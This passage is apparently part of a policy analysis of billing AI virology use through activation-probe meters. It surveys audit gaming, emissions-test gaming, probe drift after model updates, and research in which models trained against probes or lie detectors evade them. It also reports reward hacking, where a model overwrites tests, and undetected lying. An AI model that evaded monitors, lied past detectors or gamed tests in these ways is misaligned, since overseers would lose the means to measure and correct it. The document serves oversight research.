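| Price per use | Fine per hidden use | Real cut | Hidden use | Fall in the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | None | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| 1 cent | 1 cent | 10% | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| 1 cent | 5 cents | 10% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
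| 1 cent | 10 cents | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 cents | 10 cents | 20% | 25% | 45% |

Recovering only the unpaid fees, as in the second row, barely helps, because the developer keeps the money nine times out of ten. A fine of five cents halves the hidden share, and ten cents removes it. In general, the fine must be at least p/q to remove hiding entirely, which is ten times the price when audits succeed 10% of the time and a hundred times when they succeed 1% of the time. The fine must therefore rise with the price. In the last row, the regulator has doubled the fee without raising the fine, and a quarter of the use is hidden again.

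In the table, the fine that ends concealment shrinks the apparent reduction from 35% to 10%. A regulator who judged the fee by the reading would wrongly conclude that enforcement had made the policy less effective.

Real evidence is also noisier than a fixed chance of discovery implies. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator who sees only a random sample of a system's behaviour can drive out providers that break a rule and keep those that obey it. In the paper's scheme, a provider pays an entry fee for a licence, and its income under the licence depends on its test results. The regulator wants licences under which rule-breakers expect to lose money and everyone else expects to profit. The paper proves that this is possible only if every mixture of rule-breaking systems also breaks the rule and a technical condition on borderline cases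 holds.

That condition is easy to violate by accident. A rule might require a meter to catch more than 75% of virology use and more than 75% of toxicology use. If the meter catches 100% of virology use and 60% of toxicology use on one model, and the reverse on another, both models break the rule. But a provider that sends half its traffic to each model averages 80% on both and complies. The mixture's expected income is the average of the two models' incomes, so any licence that makes the mixture profitable also makes at least one of the models profitable. The regulator must therefore either admit a model that breaks the rule or exclude a provider that complies. Singh and colleagues also assume that providers respond rationally to expected gains and losses, which is more plausible for a large developer with a finance department than for a small laboratory that has never calculated its chance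 of an audit.

A regulator can publish the fine, but the chance of discovery depends on how the audits work. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated firms that report a figure in each of twelve rounds to an auditor who checks four of them. When the schedule was known in advance, one firm reported truthfully in the four checked rounds and overstated its figure by five percentage points in the other eight. The auditor never saw a discrepancy, so a policy of auditing more often after a suspicious result also failed. When the auditor drew the rounds at random and kept the draw private, the firm no longer always escaped detection.

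The number of cases also mattered. If a firm reports 40%, the rule's margin of error is about three points with 1,000 cases and nearly ten with 100, so a five-point misstatement would be detected in the larger sample but not in the smaller one. The simulated firms follow fixed scripts, so the results show what a schedule permits, not how many real firms would take advantage of it. For a capability meter, a predictable schedule helps only a company that can switch models before the auditor arrives, because a company whose one model always gives low readings is equally likely to be caught on any date.

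*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) tests a way to catch providers that overstate token counts when billing. An outside auditor with access to the model's token probabilities compares each answer's reported token count with the average number the model would use for the same text, and adds the difference to a running total of evidence. The audit detected dishonest providers within about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest one. But *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a provider that planned around this kind of audit could still over-report by about 51% without detection. The paper attributes this weakness to "any audit whose evidence comes from the audited party".

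A capability meter would read activations from the developer's own computers, so the same objection applies. In the table, q is near zero for an audit that the developer can satisfy with evidence it chooses, however often the audit takes place. Hoque and colleagues recommend evidence that the provider does not control, such as a third party's rerun of the same requests.

### Fuel ratings in Europe

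European carmakers have already faced a rule of this kind, with much more money at stake. In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each carmaker's new cars, and several countries tied car taxes to emissions at about the same time. These policies all relied on a laboratory test in which a driver drove the car through a set series of speeds on a treadmill. The carmakers funded the test facilities, and the rules let them remove optional equipment, tape over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflate the tyres. If they had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

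Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' fuel consumption on the road with their official ratings. They used records of 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers, from a Dutch company that issues fuel payment cards. Each record included the car's number plate, the amount of fuel and the odometer reading, which the driver typed in at the pump. A car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres that used 6 on the road would have a gap of 20%.

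For cars released up to 2006, the gap was mostly between 12% and 20%. It then climbed as the policies came in, reaching almost 55% for cars released in 2014. Official consumption fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while on-road consumption fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the measured gains since the policies began were false. If the formula above applied to carmakers that expected no fines for gaming, that share would mean real reductions were nearly twice as expensive for them as false ones.

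The gap grew at every carmaker the researchers compared, even after they controlled for the model of car, the date of each journey and how far each person drove. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, which may have made the gap larger in every year but would not explain why it grew. The argument's main weakness is that the rule applied to all carmakers at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The researchers call their evidence suggestive, though they cannot think of another plausible explanation.

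They also found that car buyers could benefit from the false ratings. In a simulation of the Dutch market, a rule required carmakers to lower their average fuel consumption by 5%, and they met it entirely by gaming the test. Buyers who fully believed the ratings were still €215 per household better off than under honest compliance. They lost about €17 by choosing cars on false information but gained about €232 from lower prices, because honest compliance would have been expensive and carmakers would have passed on some of the cost. Without any rule, the same gaming cost buyers €24. With the rule, gaming left buyers €375 worse off if fuel-saving technology was cheap and buyers undervalued it.

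A capability meter that reads low would probably draw fewer complaints than a token count that reads high. A customer billed for tokens that a model never generated loses money and may look for the error. When a virology meter reads low, the developer pays less and its customers probably do too, while the risk falls on people outside the transaction. The meter's keeper would have to find the error without help from anyone who uses the model.

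Competition adds to the pressure to game the test. In the simulations, a carmaker that gamed it while all the others were honest increased its profit by 38% under the rule, compared with 20% when there was no rule. A carmaker that stayed honest while all the others gamed lost 16%. These figures leave out the cost of gaming and any penalties. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that carmakers also felt safer because their rivals were doing the same. American regulators could force Volkswagen's diesels off the market, but they could hardly have done that to most new cars. The fine an AI developer can reasonably expect may also shrink as gaming spreads.

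A fuel tax would have avoided this problem, because drivers pay it on every litre they buy, however low the laboratory reading. The nearest equivalent for virology is the separate biology endpoint, whose price does not depend on a reading.

### How far the comparison holds

A carmaker can prepare one car for one day of tests, whereas a capability meter reads every request. To lower its bill, a developer would need a model that gives low readings in ordinary use and is still good at virology, which is surely harder than taping over a car's seams. Carmakers could also reuse the same tricks across their whole range, while a developer might have to start again each time the keeper refitted the probe. Nobody has published an estimate of k for a language model.

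A ban on "defeat devices" would probably not cover a model that encodes virology in an unfamiliar way. The term comes from emissions law. Volkswagen's software was a defeat device because it detected laboratory tests and switched the engine to a cleaner setting. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) applies the term to AI systems that detect an evaluation, secretly change their behaviour in response, and score better in the evaluation than in normal use. The virology model doesn't meet this definition, because it gives a low reading on every request without detecting whether it is being evaluated. It is more like an engine that emits a pollutant the test equipment cannot register.

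Audits of a capability meter raise a different problem, because a company could show the auditor a different model from the one it uses. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of Llama-4 Maverick to LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by head-to-head comparisons, but released a different version to the public. The submitted version briefly ranked second. Within days, LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected of model makers. It released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules. People had arranged the difference between the versions, as they had at Volkswagen and in the smartphones that, according to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), speed up when they run common benchmarks.

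Fear for its reputation might keep a developer from lowering the reading, but only if outsiders can find out. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment, and anyone could compare the public Maverick with the version on the leaderboard. The laboratory company's model runs on private computers and answers private questions, so the company risks little embarrassment unless an auditor has access to the model.

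A developer may also need the monitor for its own purposes, which has no close parallel among carmakers. The probes that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to detect misuse read the same kind of activations as a capability meter. A developer that made virology hard for the meter to read could easily stop its own safeguards from detecting misuse, and would then have to build new ones or accept more risk of helping someone make a weapon. That raises k, perhaps by a lot. It restrains the laboratory company much less, because the company's staff are the only users of its model and may see no need to monitor themselves. A large developer could also keep its safeguards by refitting its private probe and leaving the official meter out of date, but it would then hold a record of virology use that it had not paid for.

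How the law treats such records affects what developers choose to know. If fines apply only to deliberate concealment, a company is safer not checking what an update did to its readings. Ferrara notes that emissions law includes strict liability, which makes a company responsible for a violation whether or not anyone intended it. Such a rule would give the laboratory company a reason to test each update itself, because an accidental shift could be as expensive as a planned one.

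### Arguing with the meter

A developer that wants a lower bill can also legally dispute the meter reading. In *The Graded Kilobyte*, Sarantinos (2026) rejects any meter that assesses what a model produces, because "a meter that judges is a meter that can be argued with". He compares this to electricity billing. Early suppliers charged a monthly rate for each lamp, whether or not anyone needed the light, and cities wrote clauses into their contracts that had the lamps turned off under a full moon. From about 1889, suppliers could charge by the watt-hour, which both sides could read and which didn't depend on whether the light was useful.

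In a business proposal, Sarantinos suggests charging for AI by the kilobyte of compressed output, which anyone can measure with a free program. Compression removes most of the reward for padding an answer with repetition. A separate institution would grade the quality of answers by slipping test questions with known answers into live traffic, at about one request in 2,000, and building a profile of each seller's reliability. Sarantinos objects to meters that estimate quality, and his objection applies at least as well to a meter that decides whether a question about protein folding counts as virology. The biology endpoint comes close to his division of labour, since its bill can depend on volume alone while people decide separately which subjects belong behind it.

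Disputes can make a meter more accurate, and a laboratory company that pays for virology it never used deserves a refund. But the company will report only the errors that cost it money. Suppose the meter's keeper responds to well-founded complaints about false charges by raising the threshold. On the cyber-misuse probe that Alfano and colleagues tested, the stricter threshold raised fewer false alarms than the looser one but missed about 11 more of every 100 harmful requests. If the meter behaved the same way, about 11 more of every 100 chargeable requests would go unbilled, even if every complaint were honest and the model had not changed.

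## How far fine-tuning and distillation move representations when nobody is trying

Most changes to the laboratory company's model will have nothing to do with the meter. The company may compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, fine-tune it on new protocols, or switch to its supplier's next release. If such updates usually lowered the meter's readings, hidden use would grow even if nobody were responding to the fee, and a smaller bill would be weak evidence about the company's motives. The smaller bill would look more suspicious if updates usually raised the readings or did not change them.

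Several researchers have measured the effect of such updates by training a probe on one version of a model, freezing it, and running it on a later version. Their probes detect things like harmful requests and personal data, not skills such as virology, so the results apply to a capability meter only by analogy.

### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in up to twelve ways and retested the frozen probes at six layers, with five probes per layer, each trained on a different sample of the examples. This produced 2,520 test cells, one for each combination of model, property, update, layer and probe.

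| Update | Test cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, by method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Merged LoRA adds the LoRA add-on into the original weights, and QLoRA trains an add-on for a model that is already quantised. Quantisation methods try to keep a model's outputs the same, and they evidently keep its activations much the same too. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, and nothing in the procedure keeps the probe working. Merging the add-on made almost no difference, so the damage to the probe came from what the model had learned, not from how Duan ran it.

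The evidence is narrower than the number of test cells makes it look. Each update to each model produces 120 cells (four properties, six layers and five probes), but the QLoRA figure comes from only two trained add-ons, one per model. Both taught safety behaviour, whereas the LoRA figure also covers add-ons for general instructions and for removing personal data. The ten-point gap between LoRA and QLoRA may therefore reflect what the models were trained to do. Duan ran the safety fine-tuning three times to check that the damage was not a fluke of one run, and the median changes in AUC differed by at most 0.024.

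The damage also depended heavily on what the probe was detecting. Across all updates, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Duan suggests that models may encode fine details such as personal data in directions where activations vary little, which fine-tuning can easily disturb. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also taught the models to rewrite text without personal data, so training changed what the personal-data probe was reading.

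A virology meter could have both problems, because a specialised skill may account for little of the variation in a model's activations, and a laboratory company would fine-tune its model on biology. But retraining a behaviour does not always break the probe for it. The safety fine-tuning dealt directly with refusal, yet the refusal probe was the most stable of the four probes.

Duan mostly read activations at the last token of the prompt. In a smaller comparison of 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response and by 0.030 for those that read the prompt. A capability meter would have to read the response, because the model uses the skill while it answers, so the figures in the table may be too optimistic for a meter.

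In most cases the information survived. When Duan refitted probes on the updated models in 42 cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost. The updated models still encoded the property, but the old probes detected it less well. This supports the premise that two models can hold the same information and give different probe readings, and no one had to search for such models.

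### Distillation

Distillation is a heavier intervention than a small LoRA add-on. DeepSeek made a family of reasoning models by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its larger model, R1. Tsatsos took probes for unsafe requests from four of the original models and applied them unchanged to the distilled versions and to the original developers' chat versions.

Distillation rotated the models' safety direction (the difference-of-means direction for unsafe requests) by 31 to 35 degrees, and chat training rotated it by 17 to 34 degrees. Yet the change in the frozen probes' AUC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, where both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words, and from −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, which Tsatsos had not used for training.

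If activations scattered equally in all directions, turns of this size would have left the frozen probes on the distilled models with 14% to 18% less separation than newly trained probes could achieve. The actual loss was 2% to 12%, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that the probes ignore. The updated models had also become slightly easier for probes to read, which made up for some of the loss. In all eight comparisons, a probe trained on the updated model did better than the old probe had done on the original.

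Tsatsos also checked whether distillation had moved the safety direction more than others. He built 38 comparison directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt began with "How", and found that distillation had rotated them by similar amounts. The whole representation had shifted. A developer trying to evade a safety probe would have a reason to move the safety direction much further than the others.

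Random noise of a similar size does far more damage than these updates did. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated updates by scaling a model's activations to length 1 and adding noise. A toxicity classifier's AUC fell from about 0.85 to chance when the noise parameter was 0.02. They equate this with a rotation of about 1 degree. But in the Gaussian version, independent noise of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates has a total length of about 0.6, which rotates an activation by about 31 degrees. Distillation rotated the safety direction about as far and hardly affected the ranking, probably because training moves related inputs together, while independent noise moves each one separately. They also warn that their noise may not resemble real updates, so the collapse is poor evidence of what someone maintaining a meter should expect.

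Tsatsos's result applies to the student model. Each distilled model started as the original model on which he had trained the probe, and it kept much of the structure of that model's representations while learning from R1's outputs. He did not test a probe trained on R1, the teacher. If the laboratory company distilled its metered model into an unrelated open model, the old meter would probably be useless, since ordinary probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama and Mistral models. A probe that the keeper had already trained on the open model might still work. A keeper who expects distillation would therefore benefit from preparing probes for the popular open models that companies are likely to start from.

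### Reinforcement learning and longer training

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it example answers, is a common way to improve skills. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone barely changed models' activations. Their average cosine similarity with the original models' activations on the same prompts was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation, and the probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.002. He does not treat this as a finding about reinforcement learning in general, because testing probes on models that have hardly changed cannot show whether the probes would still work after larger changes.

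*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) took a longer look at one model and found a different result. It followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using a probe to read which of several items a prompt had paired with a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted on the later model reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The rest may reflect a real decline in how well the model kept track of the pairs, in which case the lower reading would be partly correct.

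The most severe drift appeared in the smallest models. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. The information was still present, because an affine map, which multiplies the new activations by a table of numbers and adds a constant to each, restored the old probes in all nine cases tested, including pairs of separately trained models. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the activations had stretched as well as turned. Dingeto trained only very small models, including transformers built from scratch on template stories and a model with 160 million parameters. Representations may change much more in a small network that is still learning its basic task than in a finished commercial model.

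Further training can also remove information. Dingeto had trained the 160-million-parameter model to keep certain words from the text readable in its activations, then continued ordinary training without that requirement. A newly fitted linear probe choosing among 64 words was right 99% of the time at first, 32% after 250 steps and 17% after 2,000, so refitting could not solve the problem. But the model had made little use of this information, and changing it barely affected its behaviour. A model that still does good virology has to keep the relevant knowledge in some usable form, so the same kind of loss is less likely.

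### Ranking and the threshold

An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an update that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change it. Such an update can still change the bill a lot, because the bill depends on how many scores exceed a threshold.

Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for ordinary biology requests and 3.3 for virology requests, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the ordinary requests and about 83% of the virology requests. If an update raises every score by 1.3, the same threshold flags about 15% of the ordinary requests. If the update lowers every score by 1.3, the threshold flags only 37% of the virology requests. The AUC stays at 0.99 in both cases because the two groups remain 3.3 apart.

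The table shows the effect on a company that sends 10,000 virology requests and 90,000 other biology requests a month, at ten cents per charge. In the last row, the update lowers only the virology scores, by 1.1, which brings the two groups' scores closer together.

| Change in scores | AUC | Virology requests charged | Other requests charged | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 8,340 | 890 | $923 |
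| All rise by 1.3 | 0.99 | 9,880 | 13,640 | $2,352 |
| All fall by 1.3 | 0.99 | 3,710 | 10 | $372 |
| Virology scores fall by 1.1 | 0.94 | 4,480 | 890 | $537 |

The upward shift more than doubles the bill, and 58% of the charges are false. The downward shift cuts the bill by 60% and leaves 6,290 virology requests uncharged. An AUC drop of 0.05, which Duan counted as large, can nearly halve the number of virology requests charged (last row).

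### The same effect in released models

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for this effect in real models. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then froze the probes and thresholds and switched to an updated model. Their main results cover 18 cases from 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters.

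The false-positive rate rose most between the base version of Mistral-7B and its chat version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. Detection of harmful prompts rose from 40% to 79%, while the AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. A later update, from version 0.1 of the chat model to version 0.2, had the opposite effect. Detection fell from 74% to 37%, and false positives fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, while the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Across all 18 cases, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. No AUC changed by more than 0.006, and every probe would have met Duan's criteria.

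The effect can be even larger for harmless requests that sound dangerous, which biology laboratories often send. At one middle layer, the probe flagged 48% of safe XSTest prompts after the first Mistral update, up from 5%.

Real updates shift some scores more than others. Shire and Kim tested whether changes in the average and spread of the benign scores could account for the new false-positive rates. They had recorded predictions in advance for 63 cases. The two changes together accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of those cases, compared with 73% for the change in average alone. Spread matters because the threshold is far out in the tail. In the example, if the standard deviation of the benign scores grew from 1 to 1.3 and their average stayed at 0, the meter would flag 3.7% of them instead of 1%.

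Shire and Kim also fine-tuned the Mistral base model themselves, using LoRA, to compare different training material. After 25 steps on general instructions, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, it was 21 times its target. Both kinds of training moved the average benign activation a long way, but almost none of the movement from general instructions was along the probe's direction. About 4% of the movement from safety training was along that direction, which was enough to cause the larger rise in false positives. The errors were largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 or 400, so a keeper cannot assume that a brief update is safe.

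A high similarity score between two models does not guarantee a stable false-positive rate. Shire and Kim found a CKA of at least 0.993 between the base versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 at every layer they measured, yet the false-positive rate roughly tripled.

### Where the studies still disagree

Tsatsos's finding that probes survive updates is compatible with Shire and Kim's finding that they often fail, because a probe can keep its ranking and still fail at a fixed threshold. The ranking held in both studies. Tsatsos also found that, at a fixed threshold, the probes flagged more of the harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models (between 38% and 68%) than on the original models (between 29% and 42%).

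It does not explain why Duan found such large losses in the ranking itself. The median AUC change in Duan's LoRA cells was −0.037, about four times the change in Shire and Kim's nine LoRA runs. Bakker and Louizos, whose results Shire and Kim quote, found average falls of 5.1 to 9.7 points out of 100 after training models to refuse requests. Shire and Kim could not tell whether the difference came from the models, the data, the task or the amount of training.

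The choice of layer may partly explain why the results differ. Duan included all six fixed layers in the totals, while Tsatsos, like Shire and Kim, reported main results at layers where the probe had worked best before the update. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUC fall by as much as 0.106. Duan also read a single token, while the other two studies averaged over several tokens or the whole prompt, which probably makes a probe steadier. If these differences matter, whoever maintains a meter can make it more robust by choosing the layer and reading method well, but they would still need to check the threshold.

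### What drift does to the bill

In Shire and Kim's results, ten of the eleven large changes in the false-positive rate were increases, and detection rose each time. A company that updated its model in one of those ways would have faced a higher bill, much of it for harmless requests. Ordinary drift therefore often raises the readings that concealment would lower.

However, eight of the ten rises came from an early set of nine cases that Shire and Kim chose without a fixed rule. Most of these cases compared a base model with its chat version, and the chat versions received the prompts without their usual formatting. The other nine updates, which they selected by a rule fixed in advance, are closer to what the laboratory company would do, since nearly all of them start from a model already trained to follow instructions. Only two of these nine at least doubled the false-positive rate, one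 cut it by more than half, and six did neither. In both rises, the text around the prompt also changed, which may have caused them. When Shire and Kim read the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, and chose the layer again, two further updates cut the false-positive rate by at least half and none doubled it.

The upward tendency may also be specific to probes for harm. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful, and most chat models receive some safety training. Fine-tuning on laboratory protocols might likewise raise a virology meter's readings on all biology requests, or it might lower them, and experiments on harmful prompts don't show which to expect.

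If upward and downward shifts were equally likely, the average bill in the worked example would be $1,362, or 48% more than before the update. Ordinary requests outnumber virology requests by nine to one, so an upward shift adds many false charges, while a downward shift can remove only the charges that existed. If the probe instead ranks requests less accurately because virology scores move closer to the others, and nothing else changes, the reading always falls, as in the last row of the table. The frequent AUC losses in Duan's LoRA tests could therefore mean more hidden use, but Duan did not report how many inputs the frozen probes flagged at their old thresholds, so the size of the effect is unknown.

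A lower bill after an update could therefore result from unintended drift at the laboratory company. The second Mistral update halved detection in a publicly released model, although the probe still ranked harmful prompts above benign ones almost as well as before. But nothing in these studies suggests that drift alone steadily lowers readings. Something would have to favour falls over rises, for example if a company had its overcharges corrected but didn't report its undercharges. Without such a bias, drift would be an unlikely explanation for a bill that fell after six updates in a row. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, that would happen by chance about once in 64 times.

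## What happens when the monitor's score is part of training

Drift has no reason to favour low readings, because ordinary training takes no account of the meter. Six falls in a row would be much less surprising if the developer had added the meter's score to the objective, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The objective would then be

task error + λ × score

where λ sets how much a lower score is worth compared with better work. Training pressure is the effect of that second term.

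At each update, training computes a gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the objective. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the objective. If the objective includes the monitor's score, every update can respond to that score. A company that only compares the scores of finished models gives training no such information. Training pressure only pushes scores down, whereas drift can move them either way.

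Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish two ways the score can have this effect. The developer can use it as a penalty on answers the model has written, which makes low-scoring answers more likely in future. The developer can also let the gradient pass through the probe, so that training changes the activations behind a given answer. In the second case, a virology answer that scored 2.0 in March could score 0.5 in April with the same wording.

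### Why a fixed score is a weak target

A model's score may fall because the model has stopped using virology. The score also falls, even if the model still uses virology, when training shifts every activation against the probe's direction or moves the information about virology into directions the probe ignores.

Training tends to produce whichever of these changes lowers task performance least. If the objective also rewards good virology, losing that skill lowers performance more than the alternatives do.

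Fel and colleagues analysed this in a small linear model with one input feature that improved its predictions but that they didn't want it to use. They blocked the direction that carried the feature and continued training. From the first step, the feature began to return along other directions, at a rate proportional to how much it improved the predictions. They saw something similar in a real image classifier that identified birds partly by their backgrounds. When they penalised its reliance on one fixed background direction, the model's encoding of the background moved away from that direction. Recalculating the direction every 100 steps kept the penalty aligned with the encoding.

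### Frozen and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), at ETH Zurich and Tübingen, made the most direct comparison of fixed and moving targets. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, they trained language models to be less harmful or more honest, using probe scores as the only training signal. For harmfulness, they chose two models that readily comply with harmful requests, a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and an early Mistral 7B that never had safeguards. They trained probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. Each model then wrote new answers, and the gradient passed through the probe to the model's weights.

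A score above 0 counted as harmful, and the probe's term in the objective reached zero once every token scored −1 or lower. A second term penalised changes to the models' answers to ordinary instructions. The researchers measured actual harmfulness separately with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request.

When the probe was frozen, its part of the objective fell to zero while the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40 for both models, so the models were still giving harmful answers that the probe no longer flagged. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers had fallen together, and the two groups remained separate. Scores shifted in the same way in the earlier billing example, where every score dropped by 1.3, but here training kept lowering them until no harmful answer crossed the threshold.

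In the second version of the experiment, the researchers trained the probe a little further after every model update, using the same labelled answers run through the current model. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees as the model changed, and harmfulness fell substantially. When Fel and colleagues repeated this version, the StrongREJECT score dropped from 0.70 to 0.16 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.19 on Llama. In a third version, the researchers replaced the probe with a new one after every update and got similar results to the second.

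Libon and colleagues then fitted fresh linear probes to the trained models. The table gives the results for models trained against a single linear probe, using the best layer in each case.

| Probe used in training | Harmful answers afterwards | Fresh probe's AUC, Mistral | Fresh probe's AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | Common | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Still common | 0.88 | 0.90 |
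| Continuously updated | Much rarer | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Replaced after every update | Much rarer | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With access to the activations and good labelled examples, whoever maintains the monitor could therefore have repaired it, even for the models that had evaded the frozen probe.

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B against continuously updated probes and tested it on 100 prompts that pressure a model to contradict what it has said it believes. The share of honest responses rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with a group of them. General ability stayed about the same. Newly trained probes had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 after this training, compared with 0.99 for the original model.

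The researchers computed these AUCs by running answers from existing datasets through the trained models. The results show that a trained model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text that it reads. Detecting a skill while the model uses it is harder. The fresh probe may also have been partly detecting vocabulary. When asked how to make a bomb, one trained model gave a recipe for a dessert "bomb", and the fresh probe scored that word highest. On the prompts that tested honesty under pressure, the probes were weak both before training (AUC 0.73) and after it (0.69 to 0.72).

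The models trained for harmlessness also became less harmful. They refused at most 1% of the time and instead changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced garbled text. For a virology meter, that would count as a real reduction, because a model that answers virology questions with gibberish has lost the skill. Nothing in the objective rewarded harmful answers, so training did little to preserve them once the probe could follow the models' activations. The laboratory company's objective would reward good virology, and these experiments don't show what happens when a probe that adapts during training opposes a skill the developer wants to keep.

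Updating the probe during training did not keep the original probe accurate. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether the probe used in training stayed fixed or changed, while a new probe reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. A developer could therefore make its model safer by training against its own misuse probe and, without meaning to, make a meter kept by an outside party unreliable.

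### Penalties without a gradient through the probe

A developer may be able to see the meter's readings but not compute gradients through it. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this kind of setup. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a linear lie detector on 5% of them. The detector then influenced simulated human ratings of the rest, in which a truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. The detector played no other part in training, and it always used the original model's activations, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote.

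The result depended partly on how many lies the detector caught. In the training method GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from their relative scores. Models trained this way with detectors that caught less than about 70% of lies lied in more than 85% of their answers. A model trained with a detector that caught 95% lied 8% of the time.

The switch comes at such a high detection rate because the models could try different wordings and learn which kinds of lies the detector missed. Without that learning, a detector that catches 70% of lies would make a lie worth −0.1 points on average (0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1), far less than the 1 point for telling the truth. When Cundy and Gleave used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs and doesn't let the model experiment, fewer than 25% of answers were deceptive at realistic detection rates.

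The third influence was regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. With GRPO and a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the deception rate close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend detection rates above 90%, training methods that limit experimentation, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and separate monitors to check for evasion.

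Wehner and Fritz found a similar contrast between training methods in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025), a small study with one run per condition. When they used a probe's scores only to choose which of two answers a model should prefer, the probe's AUC was 0.977 after training. When they put the score into the training objective, with the gradient passing through the probe, the AUC ended between 0.942 and 0.958, compared with 0.974 after the same training without the probe. New probes fitted after training recovered most of the lost AUC.

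Later work weakens the recommendation about detection rates. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on hard programming problems that it could appear to solve by overwriting the tests. They penalised answers that a monitor flagged as cheating, but in most runs the model learned to cheat anyway. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy and random errors worked at least as well as real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The models could learn the real monitors' mistakes because those mistakes followed a pattern. A capability meter's mistakes would also follow patterns, so a high detection rate at launch would be weak evidence of how well the meter would work after a model had trained against it.

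Wong and colleagues also found that a penalty can change a model's internals without any gradient through the probe. In their main probe experiment, the models first learned forms of cheating that the probe already missed. Later their activations also shifted. For the same text, the probe's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were on average about 0.24 lower with the trained models' activations than with the original model's. Cundy and Gleave could not have seen this effect, because their detector never read the trained model's activations.

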